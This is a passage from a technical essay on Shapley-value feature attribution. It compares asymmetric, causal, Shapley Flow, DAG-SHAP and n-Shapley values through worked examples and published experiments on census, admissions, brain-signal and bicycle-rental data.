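The case that motivated Frye and colleagues has a negative dividend. The model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_2$, where $x_1$ causes $x_2$ and the two are always equal. Both features average 0 and equal 1 at the input to be explained, so there is 1 unit of credit to share.

Under conditional removal, knowing either feature reveals the other, so $v(\{1\})=v(\{2\})=v(\{1,2\})=1$. Each single feature has a dividend of 1, and the pair has a dividend of −1, which corrects for counting the same information twice. The Shapley value splits this correction equally, so each feature gets ½. The distal choice puts $x_2$ last and assigns it the whole correction, so $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0.

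Under marginal removal, the analyst draws $x_2$ independently of $x_1$, so $v(\{1\})=0$, while $v(\{2\})$ and $v(\{1,2\})$ are both 1. The only nonzero dividend belongs to $x_2$ alone, so $x_2$ receives all the credit under every ordering.

| Removal operator | Shapley value ($x_1$, $x_2$) | Distal ASV | Proximate ASV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | ½, ½ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Marginal | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

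The marginal scores correctly describe a function that uses only $x_2$, but a causal order cannot change them. The same holds for any model that adds up separate effects of its features, however strongly those features depend on one another in the data. Under marginal removal, the dividends of all groups of two or more features are zero, so every ordering gives the same scores. If the model does have interactions, the ordering changes how credit is divided, but the amounts come from the model's formula and the features' separate distributions or joint background values. They do not account for how a cause changes its effects. The drop from 6 to 2 in the running example was a shift of this kind, so it is not evidence that feature 1 has little causal influence.

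A causal order thus has its intended effect only if the removal operator accounts for dependence between features. For this reason, Frye and colleagues assume conditional removal throughout, remarking that one cannot incorporate causal knowledge "without first getting the correlations right". Causal removal also accounts for dependence, and it gives the same values of $v$ as conditional removal when $x_1$ is known. The two treat $x_1$ differently when only $x_2$ is known, because setting an effect gives no information about its cause, but the model here uses only $x_2$, so $v(\{2\})$ is 1 under both.

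An imperfect copy gives less extreme results. Suppose both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and the input is still (1, 1). Under conditional removal, knowing $x_1$ now raises the expected output to 0.8. The Shapley value gives 0.4 to $x_1$ and 0.6 to $x_2$, while the distal ASV gives 0.8 to $x_1$ and 0.2 to $x_2$, the part of its value that $x_1$ does not predict.

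The order has to come from outside the data, because two features that always agree look the same whichever one causes the other. An analyst who gets the direction wrong will give all the credit to the wrong feature. A Bayesian network, which represents a joint distribution by a graph with arrows, can conveniently supply both the conditional averages and the permitted orderings. Companeetz and colleagues consider this justified only when the network reflects the real causal structure, since its arrows need not be causal.

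### Weights and precedence in game theory

In his doctoral thesis, also from 1953, Shapley proposed a weighted version of the value that allows unequal treatment. Kalai and Samet later worked out which axioms characterise it. In its basic form, each player $i$ has a positive weight $\lambda_i$, and the members of a group divide their dividend in proportion to their weights. In the running example, weights of 1, 1 and 2 give feature 3 half of the trio's dividend, and the scores become 5.5, 3.5 and 3.

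Kalai and Samet show that this is also an average over random orderings. One draws each ordering from last place to first, choosing among the remaining players with probabilities proportional to their weights. The first member of a group $A$ to be chosen is the last of that group to arrive, so player $i \in A$ arrives last in $A$ with probability $\lambda_i/\sum_{j\in A}\lambda_j$.

They also allow some players to have zero weight relative to others. The players then form blocks that arrive one after another, and each group's dividend goes only to its members from the latest block represented in it. Frye and colleagues use this arrangement for their census data, with four features, including age and sex, in the first block, eight others in the second, and equal weights within each block.

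However, weights and blocks cannot express every causal graph. One example has three features, where feature 1 causes feature 2 and nothing is known about feature 3. Feature 3 arrives after feature 1 in two of the three permitted orderings, so it would need twice the weight of feature 1. Feature 2 arrives after feature 3 in two of the three, so it would need twice the weight of feature 3. Feature 1 would then still arrive after feature 2 one time in five, although the graph forbids it. *How to share when context matters* (Thisse and Billot, 2005) identifies the general condition that fails here as Luce's choice axiom, which requires the ratio between two members' shares to stay the same whoever else is in the group.

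Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern solved this problem in 1992 by working with precedence constraints directly. *Information Decomposition based on Cooperative Game Theory* (2019) explains that under such constraints, not every subset of players is a valid coalition. Faigle and Kern's value averages over all permitted orderings with equal weight, which is the same as the distal choice. They replaced symmetry with an axiom about "hierarchical strength", the share of permitted orderings in which a player arrives last in a given group. The axiom requires that, other things being equal, two players' scores be in the same ratio as their hierarchical strengths.

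All these constraints are absolute, but an expert may be only fairly confident that one feature causes another. In their paper on the copier attack, Lee and colleagues replace the prohibition with a penalty. Each ordering gets a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta V}$, where $V$ is the total strength of the relations that the ordering violates and $\beta$ sets how heavily violations are penalized. Suppose the penalty makes an ordering with feature 2 before feature 1 a third as likely as one with feature 1 before feature 2. The scores in the running example are then 4, 6 and 2, between the Shapley scores of 6, 4 and 2 and the distal scores of 2, 8 and 2. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting the scores over a range of $\beta$, because no later test can show which value is right.

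### What the remaining axioms determine

Frye and colleagues are wrong to state that ASVs "uniquely satisfy" efficiency, linearity and null. First, ASVs are a family of rules, with a member for each distribution over orderings, and every member satisfies the three axioms. Every row of the running example's table does, for instance. Second, some rules outside the family also satisfy them.

The theorem behind the claim comes from Robert Weber's *Probabilistic values for games* (1988), which examines what each of Shapley's axioms contributes. Game theorists call members of this family random-order values or quasivalues. Frye and colleagues credit the first relaxation of symmetry to a 2002 handbook chapter by Dov Monderer and Dov Samet, but Weber's work is older, and Shapley's weighted values are older still.

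Weber's theorem has a fourth condition, monotonicity. If adding a feature never lowers $v$, then no feature may receive a negative score. The rules that satisfy efficiency, linearity, null and monotonicity are exactly the random-order values.

Without monotonicity, the other conditions allow negative weights. For example, the order 1, 2, 3 could have a weight of 1.5 and the order 3, 2, 1 a weight of −0.5. The weights sum to 1, so the scores still sum to the full output, and linearity and null still hold. *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games* (Khmelnitskaya, 1999) uses weights of this kind to show that monotonicity does not follow from the other conditions. In the running example, feature 1 raises the output of every coalition it joins, but it gets a score of $1.5\cdot 2-0.5\cdot 12=-3$. Features 2 and 3 get 6 and 9.

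By contrast, Khmelnitskaya proves that with three or more players, linearity can be replaced with the requirement that a player's score depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. Together with efficiency, null and a slightly different form of monotonicity, this requirement again gives exactly the random-order values, and linearity follows.

According to Thisse and Billot, the three axioms alone allow any division of a group's dividend among its members, as long as the shares sum to 1, and the rules for different groups can be unrelated. The result is an ASV only if a single distribution over orderings can produce all the shares.

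Forbidding negative shares is not enough to ensure this. Suppose the pair {1, 2} gives its whole dividend to player 1, and the trio {1, 2, 3} gives its whole dividend to player 2. No distribution over orderings can produce both, because player 2 would always have to arrive last in the trio but also arrive before player 1. In Shapley's glove market, where player 1 owns the only left glove, this rule gives player 2 nothing from the pair and the trio's dividend of −1. Player 2 would therefore have to pay a dollar, even though player 2's glove never makes any coalition worse off.

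Monotonicity rules out such cases but doesn't determine the distribution over orderings, and ten features have 3,628,800 orderings to weight. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) narrows the choice with an axiom called maximal support. The axiom applies to simple games in which a coalition earns 1 if it contains a certain group of features and 0 otherwise, where the group includes all known causes of its members. Only members with no effects in the group may receive credit. The axiom and Weber's four conditions together restrict the weights to orderings in which known causes come before their effects.

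The distal choice gives those orderings equal weight, which requires a further assumption that Lee and colleagues state as a separate axiom. This assumption affects the scores. If the analyst knows only that feature 1 causes feature 2, the orders 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 both respect the graph. In the running example, the first order gives scores of 2, 4 and 6, while the second gives 2, 10 and 0.

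## What asymmetric Shapley values show, and what an ordering cannot encode

Frye and colleagues tried ASVs on income prediction, college admissions, brain signals and feature selection, and reported global scores in each test. To compute these scores, they explained the probability that the model gives to each example's correct label, then averaged the explanations over the data. The scores add up to a gain in accuracy, which is how often one would be right by drawing labels at random from the model's predicted probabilities, minus how often one would be right without knowing any features. Ordinary accuracy counts only the model's most probable label.

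### Sex and income in the census

The income test used the census network from the comparison of removal operators. This network has two hidden layers of 100 units and an ordinary accuracy of 84.7%. The ordering placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Sex had a relatively small Shapley value under conditional removal but the largest ASV, about 3 percentage points of accuracy. That is substantial in this dataset, where all twelve features together can add at most 36 points. The two income classes make up 76% and 24% of the data, so guessing at those rates is already right about 64% of the time.

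The score rises because sex predicts marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, which in turn predict income. The symmetric average includes many orderings in which some of those features come before sex, and sex adds little once they are known. The ASV does not show that the network uses sex directly, since conditional removal can credit a feature that the network does not use.

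Each of the four root causes had an ASV at least as high as its Shapley value. Frye and colleagues attribute this to the ordering, but it also depends on the data and the model. In the running example, placing feature 1 first reduced its credit.

### A test for discrimination

The second test concerns unresolved discrimination, which Kilbertus and colleagues defined in 2017. It occurs when a sensitive attribute such as gender affects a decision other than through approved "resolving" variables. In college admissions, department can be a resolving variable, because men and women may apply to different departments and some departments may admit fewer applicants. Frye and colleagues therefore put department before gender in the ordering, so that gender gets credit only for what it adds once the department is known.

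*Asymmetric Shapley values: incorporating causal knowledge into model-agnostic explainability* tests the method on two artificial datasets that record gender, test score, department and admission decision. In the fair dataset, admission depends only on test score and department. In the unfair one, it also depends on an unrecorded referral, which two thirds of men and one third of women receive. A small network trained on each dataset reached 73.6% accuracy on the fair data and 73.2% on the unfair data. Gender's asymmetric Shapley value was close to zero for the fair data and clearly positive for the unfair data, where the network could use gender as a clue to the missing referral. Ordinary Shapley values cannot distinguish the two cases, because they generally give gender a nonzero score in both.

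The published description contains an error. According to the text, 62% of men and 38% of women gain admission in the fair dataset, because most women choose the more competitive department. The printed formula for the probability of admission is

$$\text{sigmoid}(x_2+2x_3-1),$$

where $x_2$ is the test score and $x_3$ is 1 for the department that 80% of women and 20% of men choose. The sigmoid function rises with its input, so this department is the easier one, and the formula admits about 62% of women and 38% of men. Swapping the department labels restores the figures in the text. In the unfair dataset the swap gives 66% and 34%, near the reported 64% and 36%. The slip does not affect the logic of the test, since gender adds nothing beyond department in the fair data under either labelling.

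A larger problem is that a global score of zero does not prove that a network is fair. Suppose a department has equal numbers of male and female applicants and admits half of each, but a network gives every man a 0.6 probability of admission and every woman 0.4. Learning that an applicant is a man raises the predicted probability of the correct label by 0.1 if he was admitted and lowers it by 0.1 if he was not. For women, the signs are reversed. These changes cancel, so gender's global ASV is 0, although the network treats men and women differently. An auditor would find the difference by explaining each applicant's predicted probability of admission, where gender's score is +0.1 for every man and −0.1 for every woman.

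The test can also wrongly suggest that the college's admissions process is unfair. Suppose that unrecorded ability influences both the choice of department and admission, and that gender influences only the choice. Men and women in the same department may then differ in average ability, so gender predicts admission. A network trained on this data would learn to use gender, and gender would get a nonzero ASV. That score would correctly describe the network, even though the college did not discriminate.

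Statisticians call this effect collider bias, because two causes "collide" in a shared effect. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) illustrates it with a blood test for diabetes. Diabetes and a large breakfast both raise blood glucose, but the breakfast doesn't affect whether the patient has diabetes. Given a high glucose reading, diabetes is less likely if the patient ate a large breakfast, because the breakfast offers another explanation for the reading. Conditional Shapley values therefore make a large breakfast look protective. The distal ordering avoids this mistake, since breakfast comes before glucose and predicts nothing by itself. The proximate ordering puts glucose first and so credits breakfast with all of the misleading association. The discrimination test has the same weakness, because it puts an effect before its cause.

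### Brain signals and feature selection

The third test used one-second recordings of electrical brain activity, each divided into 178 time steps. A recurrent network, which reads its input in sequence, detected epileptic seizures with 98.3% accuracy. For the ASVs, Frye and colleagues required earlier steps to come before later ones in the ordering. The ASVs fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps, while the Shapley values varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole second.

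But they also changed the removal method. According to the paper's appendix, they computed the Shapley values with marginal removal and the ASVs with conditional removal, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from the ordering. A fair comparison would also include Shapley values under conditional removal. The ordering probably explains much of the difference, because each recording is an arbitrary snapshot of continuous activity and no part of it should be more informative than the rest. For the same reason, reversing the time order would presumably move the credit to the last 25 steps. The result is good evidence that a short stretch of signal is enough, but not that the beginning of the second has special importance.

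The fourth test used the same scores for feature selection. Let $A(S)$ be the network's accuracy, in the random-drawing sense, when it knows only the features in $S$. With a single fixed order, the global ASVs $\Phi_1,\dots,\Phi_t$ of the first $t$ steps sum to

$$\sum_{s\le t}\Phi_s=A(\{1,\dots,t\})-A(\emptyset).$$

This follows from the definition and holds for any model. The definition does not guarantee that $A(\{1,\dots,t\})$ also predicts the accuracy of a new network trained on those steps alone, so that needs testing. The prediction should hold if the original network has learned the true probability of each label given all features. Averaging that probability over the missing features, conditional on the known ones, gives the label's true probability given the known features, and no model can do better with that information.

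Frye and colleagues trained a separate network five times for each cut-off $t$, and its accuracy closely followed the cumulative ASVs. This is the strongest of the four results because it checks the scores against an independent measurement, but it comes from one dataset and a very accurate network. The method also saves less work than it seems to, because it avoids retraining the classifier but requires training a model of the missing features. To assess a set of features that does not come first in the chosen order, the analyst needs a different order.

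### Replacing observation with intervention

None of these tests checks whether the scores measure causal effects. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, also aim to include causal knowledge but argue that this doesn't require unequal weights. Their causal Shapley values give every ordering the same weight, so symmetry still holds. They include causal knowledge through causal removal, which sets the known features instead of observing them.

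The approach also lets them divide each contribution into a direct and an indirect effect. Take one ordering, and let $P$ be the features before $i$ and $L$ the features after it. The direct effect is the change from replacing the random $X_i$ with its actual value $x_i$, while the later features keep their previous distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_P,x_i,X_L)\mid do(x_P)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_P,X_i,X_L)\mid do(x_P)\right].$$

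The indirect effect is the further change when the later features respond to the new value:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_P,x_i,X_L)\mid do(x_P,x_i)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_P,x_i,X_L)\mid do(x_P)\right].$$

A feature's direct and indirect effects add up to its whole contribution in a given ordering. Marginal removal does not adjust the later features to that feature's value, so it leaves only direct effects.

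Heskes and colleagues compare the methods on a model that uses only $x_2$, with four causal explanations for the same correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The table shows the results of applying their formulas to the imperfect copy from the previous section, with a correlation of 0.8 and the input (1, 1). Each cell lists the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

| Source of the correlation | Marginal | Conditional | Distal ASV | Causal | Causal, distal order |
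|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | 0, 1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | 0, 1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Hidden common cause | 0, 1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Each influences the other | 0, 1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 |

All credit to $x_1$ is indirect, since the model does not use it. Marginal and conditional removal each give scores that do not depend on the causal structure. ASVs differ between the first two rows but not between the last two, because neither feature comes before the other in either of those. If the features share a hidden cause, changing $x_1$ would not change $x_2$ or the output, yet $x_1$ gets an ASV of 0.4. An ordering can encode which of two features comes first, but it cannot encode that neither affects the other.

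### When conditioning and intervening agree

In the first two rows, the distal ASV equals the causal score computed with the same ordering. This is true in general if the analyst knows the complete causal graph and no hidden variable influences more than one feature. In any ordering that puts causes first, the features $P$ that have arrived at a given point include all of their own causes. The graph lets one write the joint probability of all features as a product, with one factor for each feature given its direct causes, $\mathrm{pa}(j)$. The factors for $P$ involve only features in $P$, so their product is the probability of $x_P$. Dividing by it gives the conditional distribution of the remaining features:

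$$p(x_L\mid x_P)=\frac{\prod_{j\in P}p(x_j\mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(j)})\prod_{j\in L}p(x_j\mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(j)})}{\prod_{j\in P}p(x_j\mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(j)})}=\prod_{j\in L}p(x_j\mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(j)}).$$

Intervening on $P$ removes the factors for the features in $P$ and leaves the others unchanged. The remaining product over $L$ is the same as under conditioning, so both give the same $v(P)$.

Conditioning and intervening no longer agree if $P$ contains an effect without its cause. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) includes a small example in which $X$ causes $Y$ and the model outputs $0.5X+0.5Y$. When $X$ and $Y$ are both 1, conditioning on $X$ and intervening to set $X$ give the same expected output, 1. For $Y$, conditioning gives 0.889 and intervening gives 0.75, because observing a high $Y$ suggests a high $X$, while setting $Y$ doesn't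 change $X$. The Shapley values of $X$ and $Y$ are about 0.31 and 0.19 with conditioning, and 0.375 and 0.125 with intervening. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) reports that the two operations give the same value for half of the coalitions in one of its test graphs.

Hidden common causes make ASVs differ from causal effects even when the ordering is right. Suppose setting $x_1$ to 1 raises the expected value of $x_2$ by 0.5, but a hidden variable also makes the two rise together, so observing $x_1=1$ raises the expected value of $x_2$ by 0.8. For the model $f=x_2$, the distal ASV of $x_1$ is 0.8, while its causal effect is 0.5. Both calculations use the same order of arrival, so no choice of weights on the orderings can remove the error.

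Incomplete knowledge has a similar effect. The census test allowed the eight later features to be added in any order, including orders with occupation before education. If education influences occupation, conditioning differs from intervening in those cases. The proximate choice deliberately puts effects before their causes, so its scores generally have no such causal interpretation.

The shapr package by Jullum and colleagues computes both, so the methods can be compared in one program. Following Heskes and colleagues, they explained a tree-based model of daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with seven features. They placed the long-term trend first, then two season variables, then four weather variables. Only 20 of the 128 coalitions are consistent with this ordering. They assumed a hidden common cause for the season variables only. Conditional and causal removal gave nearly identical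 ASVs.

The assumptions almost guarantee this agreement, so it is weak evidence that conditioning is a good substitute for intervening. Under this graph, the two operations can differ only when one season variable is known and the other is missing, which happens in two of the 20 coalitions. A dataset with hidden causes between the season and the weather would be a harder test.

### Which explanation of a warm day?

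The choice between equal and unequal weights had a much larger effect on the bicycle data. In the comparison by Jullum and colleagues, ASVs often gave large scores to the main season variable and near-zero scores to temperature, while marginal and conditional Shapley values gave temperature more credit.

Heskes and colleagues illustrate the difference with two days in 2012, 10 October and 3 December. Both had a temperature of about 13°C and predicted rentals of just over 6,000, which is low for October and high for December. Marginal removal explained both days in almost the same way, by temperature. ASVs put most of the emphasis on the season. Causal Shapley values credited both temperature and season, which Heskes and colleagues consider the most natural explanation.

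They argue from psychology that people tend to explain an event by comparing it with what is normal, and 13°C is mild for December but cool for October. However, they also cite evidence that people tend to blame the root cause of a chain of events in time, which favours ASVs. They ran no user studies but call for them. The example shows that the methods answer different questions, but not which answer people would find more useful.

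Some later work also changes what the scores explain. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) defines a coalition's value as the expected real outcome after an intervention, using a causal model learned from data. It criticises ASVs for restricting which orderings are permitted, and aims to isolate each feature's total causal effect. These scores can help someone learn what causes bicycle rentals, but they explain the network's output only as far as the network predicts rentals correctly.

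### If the graph is wrong

Both approaches depend on the causal graph. Frye and colleagues acknowledge that incorrect causal information would undo the benefits of ASVs, and advise users to include only relationships a domain expert has verified. They regard this as a trade-off for flexibility rather than a flaw.

Heskes and colleagues reply that ASVs are unusually sensitive to such mistakes. Their example is a network that computes XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. If the inputs are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average output is ½, and knowing one input doesn't change it. When the output is 1, the remaining ½ is a dividend of the pair, and the Shapley value gives ¼ to each input. If the analyst then adds an arrow from $x_1$ to $x_2$ with a strength of zero, the data and the network stay the same, and so do the marginal, conditional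 and causal Shapley values. But the ASVs change to 0 and ½, because $x_2$ now always comes last and is credited with the whole dividend.

Heskes and colleagues confirmed this by training networks 100 times for each strength of the link, on samples of 100 examples. As the link weakened, the causal Shapley values of the two inputs approached each other, but the ASVs stayed far apart. One can defend the ASVs as a correct account of what each input adds in the stated order, but the order affects the scores however strongly or weakly $x_1$ influences $x_2$. The example also contradicts the claim in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* that symmetric and asymmetric values are identical under marginal removal. Marginal and conditional removal are the same when inputs are independent, so the jump occurs under both. The claim holds for models without interactions.

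Some changes to the graph affect the scores much more than others. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* tests this by adding and deleting arrows in a causal graph of the census features. After many single changes, the new scores had correlations above 0.97 with the old ones. Removing critical arrows or splitting the graph into separate parts caused larger shifts. The scores were stable when a change barely affected which features came first. An analyst can use this test to find the arrows that affect the scores most, but it cannot show whether those arrows are right.

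*Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to rely less on experts by learning the graph with the PC algorithm, which infers causal links from patterns of statistical independence. But the four causal structures in the table all produce the same data on $x_1$ and $x_2$, so no algorithm can tell them apart from that data alone, even though they require different scores. More features can help determine the direction of some arrows, but Frye and colleagues note that the performance of methods for learning the graph varies widely.

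### Crediting arrows instead of features

Another objection is that ASVs can give most of the credit to a feature the network never uses. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) describes a model that predicts whether a pavement is slippery. Its inputs are the season, rain, whether a sprinkler is on and whether the pavement is wet, but it uses only the last two. If the season determines everything else, ASVs give it all the credit, and a reader would not learn that turning off the sprinkler could change the prediction. Marginal removal has the opposite problem, because it gives the season no credit. Causal Shapley values divide the credit between causes and effects, so a feature can lose credit merely because its effects are also in the graph.

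A defender of ASVs can answer that the season's score describes how the prediction comes about in the world, not how the network computes it. This is again the dispute over whether an attribution should be true to the data or to the model. Wang and colleagues try to avoid this choice by giving credit to the arrows of the causal graph, including those that lead into the model.

Their method compares the input with a single background example. Each arrow passes a feature's value to the next feature or to the model, and a removed arrow keeps passing the background value. The algorithm follows one path at a time from a root cause to the output, updates the values along it, and credits any change in the output to every arrow on the path. It then averages over different orders of the paths. As in a flow, the credit entering a feature equals the credit leaving it.

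In the imperfect copy example, let the background be (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), and suppose $x_2$ equals $0.8x_1$ plus independent noise, which accounts for the remaining 0.2. The arrow from $x_1$ to $x_2$ gets 0.8, the arrow from the noise to $x_2$ gets 0.2, and the arrow from $x_2$ to the model gets 1. Measuring credit at the sources gives 0.8 for $x_1$ and 0.2 for the noise, which matches the distal ASVs, while measuring it in the same diagram where features enter the model gives 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, as marginal removal does.

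Wang and colleagues tested the method on a health survey of 9,932 people with 18 measurements. For linear models, where they could calculate the true effects, they measured each method's average error:

| Method | Error for direct effects | Error for indirect effects |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal removal | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Conditional removal | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| ASV | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Shapley Flow | 0.0 | 0.0 |

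The comparison favours Shapley Flow, since the other methods produce one number per feature and cannot match two different effects at once. A nonlinear model provides a more informative example. For a 40-year-old compared with a 35-year-old, conditional removal gave age a score of −0.26, as if the extra years reduced the risk of death. Marginal removal gave 0.10 and the ASV was 0.16. The negative score came from orderings in which the person's low serum magnesium was known before age. The low magnesium suggested someone older than 40, so learning the true age lowered the predicted risk. Putting age first prevents this, which is an advantage of ASVs over conditional Shapley values.

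Shapley Flow needs a complete causal graph, while ASVs can use a few known relations. Wang and colleagues call their own graph for the health data an oversimplification.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, raise a different objection to ASVs, which is that a cause never gets credit for what it contributes jointly with its effects, because it must come before them in the ordering. They also object that causal Shapley values credit an effect for influence it inherited from its cause. Their method, DAG-SHAP, treats each arrow in the graph as a player and requires arrows into a feature to come before arrows out of it. A feature's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing arrows.

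In the main DAG-SHAP example, $x_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1, $x_2$ is $x_1$ plus independent noise from the same range, and the output is the larger of the two. For the input (1, 2) and a starting output of 0, causal Shapley values are ¾ for $x_1$ and 1¼ for $x_2$. DAG-SHAP gives 1½ and ½, which reverses the ranking. But restricting the causal Shapley calculation to the order $x_1$, $x_2$ gives the same values, so the example shows no advantage of DAG-SHAP over ASVs.

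DAG-SHAP and ASVs do give different scores on XOR. With an arrow of zero strength from $x_1$ to $x_2$, DAG-SHAP allows three orders of the three arrows. In two of them, the arrow from $x_2$ to the model comes after the one from $x_1$ to the model, so the scores are ⅙ for $x_1$ and ⅓ for $x_2$, compared with ASVs of 0 and ½. DAG-SHAP gives the cause some credit for the joint effect, but an arrow that carries no influence still moves the scores away from ¼ each.

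## n-Shapley values: from one number per feature to a full decomposition

Asymmetric Shapley values change how features divide a dividend, but they still give one number per feature, so they cannot show which features interact. Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values keep the equal treatment of features and score single features, pairs, triples, and so on, up to groups of a chosen size $n$, called the order of the explanation. When $n$ equals the number of features, $d$, the scores are the terms of a formula for the model itself. n-Shapley values are unrelated to KNN-Shapley, a method for valuing training data.

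### Generalized additive models

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces the weights with functions that can have any shape:

$$f(x)=f_\emptyset+f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_d(x_d).$$

The standard reference on generalized additive models (GAMs) is a 1990 book by Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani. People can understand a GAM by plotting its functions one at a time. In a GAM of house prices, for example, the curve for floor area is the same for old and new houses.

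That is also the model's main restriction, because it rules out interactions. A GAM of order $n$ relaxes this by allowing functions of up to $n$ features at once:

$$f(x)=\sum_{S\subseteq N,\;|S|\le n}f_S(x_S).$$

A GAM of order 2 is still fairly easy to read, since each function of two features can be plotted as a heat map. *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) reports that orders 1 and 2 are often enough to match the best models on tabular data. Few researchers have tested this on images and language, and the paper's experiment on classifying bird pictures showed a large gap between additive models and other networks.

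The running example, $f=2x_1+4x_1x_2+6x_1x_2x_3$, is a GAM of order 3. The model $g=6x_1+4x_2+2x_3$ has the same Shapley values at the input (1, 1, 1) but is a GAM of order 1.

If the order equals the number of features, every function is a GAM, because the last term can be the whole function. But there are many ways to write the same function as a GAM. The product $x_1x_2$ can stand as a single term for the pair, or it can be split into a constant, two single-feature terms and a different pair term:

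$$x_1x_2=1+(x_1-1)+(x_2-1)+(x_1-1)(x_2-1).$$

Neither feature has an effect of its own in the first version, while both do in the second. So any method that explains a model with such a decomposition needs a rule for choosing one.

### Adding groups without changing the total

n-Shapley values build on the Shapley interaction index, which averages the discrete derivative of a group $S$ over coalitions of the other features. For a single feature, it is the Shapley value. Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria*, give a convenient formula for it in terms of dividends:

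$$I(S)=\sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{m(T)}{|T|-|S|+1}.$$

The index of a group $S$ sums a share of the dividend of every group $T$ that contains $S$. Each share is the dividend divided by the number of members $T$ would have if $S$ counted as one. In the running example, the pair {1, 2} has an index of $4+\tfrac62=7$. The pairs {1, 3} and {2, 3} each have an index of 3, all of it from the trio's dividend, and the trio has an index of 6.

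One cannot simply list these numbers next to the Shapley values. The Shapley values already sum to the full output of 12, and the three pairs would bring the total to 25, because each joint effect would count once for the pair and again for its members. Bordt and von Luxburg correct the scores of the smaller groups each time they add a larger size:

$$\Phi_S^n=\begin{cases}I(S)&\text{if }|S|=n,\\[4pt]\Phi_S^{n-1}+B_{n-|S|}\displaystyle\sum_{\substack{K\subseteq N\setminus S\\|K|=n-|S|}}I(S\cup K)&\text{if }|S|<n.\end{cases}$$

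The recursion starts from the Shapley values at $n=1$. The factors $B_k$ are the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that mathematicians have used since the early eighteenth century in formulas for sums of powers. It begins with $B_0=1$, $B_1=-\tfrac12$, $B_2=\tfrac16$, $B_3=0$ and $B_4=-\tfrac1{30}$, and each number after the first follows from the earlier ones through

$$\sum_{k=0}^{q}\binom{q+1}{k}B_k=0\qquad\text{for }q\ge1.$$

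The Bernoulli numbers appear here because the total has to stay the same. When a group of size $n$ enters with the index $I(A)$, each of its smaller subsets of size $s$ changes by $B_{n-s}\,I(A)$, and there are $\binom{n}{s}$ such subsets. The changes cancel if

$$1+\sum_{s=1}^{n-1}\binom{n}{s}B_{n-s}=0.$$

For a pair, this gives $1+2B_1=0$, so half of the pair's index is subtracted from each member. For a trio, it gives $1+3B_1+3B_2=0$. Subtracting half of the trio's index from each of its three pairs removes one and a half times the index, which is too much by half the index, so a sixth is added back to each single feature. Each new order determines one new factor. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) accordingly describes the Bernoulli numbers as the only weights that preserve the total.

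Lundberg and colleagues had already proposed the scores for $n=2$ in 2018, calling them Shapley interaction values. Later papers, including *KernelSHAP-IQ*, often call the general version k-Shapley values or k-SII.

### The running example at every order

With three features there are only three orders to compute. At $n=2$, the pairs keep their interaction indices of 7, 3 and 3, and each feature loses half the indices of the two pairs it belongs to:

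- Feature 1: $6-\tfrac12(7+3)=1$.
- Feature 2: $4-\tfrac12(7+3)=-1$.
- Feature 3: $2-\tfrac12(3+3)=-1$.

At $n=3$, the trio enters with 6. Each pair loses half of that, or 3, and each single feature gains a sixth, or 1.

| Group | $n=1$ | $n=2$ | $n=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| {2} | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| {3} | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | | 7 | 4 |
| {1, 3} | | 3 | 0 |
| {2, 3} | | 3 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} | | | 6 |
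| Sum | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The last column contains the model's coefficients, 2, 4 and 6, and zeros everywhere else. The middle column is harder to interpret. Features 2 and 3 have negative scores, although adding either one never lowers the output of any coalition. The pair {2, 3} has a score of 3, although the two features produce nothing without feature 1.

Both oddities come from the trio's dividend of 6, which has no term of its own at $n=2$. Feature 2's Shapley value includes a third of this dividend, or 2. The two pairs that contain feature 2 each receive half of it, or 3. The correction then subtracts half of each pair's score from feature 2, which removes 3 of the trio's dividend when feature 2 had received only 2, leaving −1. Feature 2 has no effect of its own to offset this, and the correction removes exactly its share of the pair's dividend of 4.

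### Scores as an approximation

The negative scores make more sense as parts of an approximation. Fumagalli and colleagues add up the scores of all groups inside a coalition and compare the sum with the coalition's actual value:

| Coalition | $v(S)$ | Sum of scores, $n=1$ | Sum of scores, $n=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| {2} | 0 | 4 | −1 |
| {3} | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| {1, 2} | 6 | 10 | 7 |
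| {1, 3} | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| {2, 3} | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 12 | 12 | 12 |

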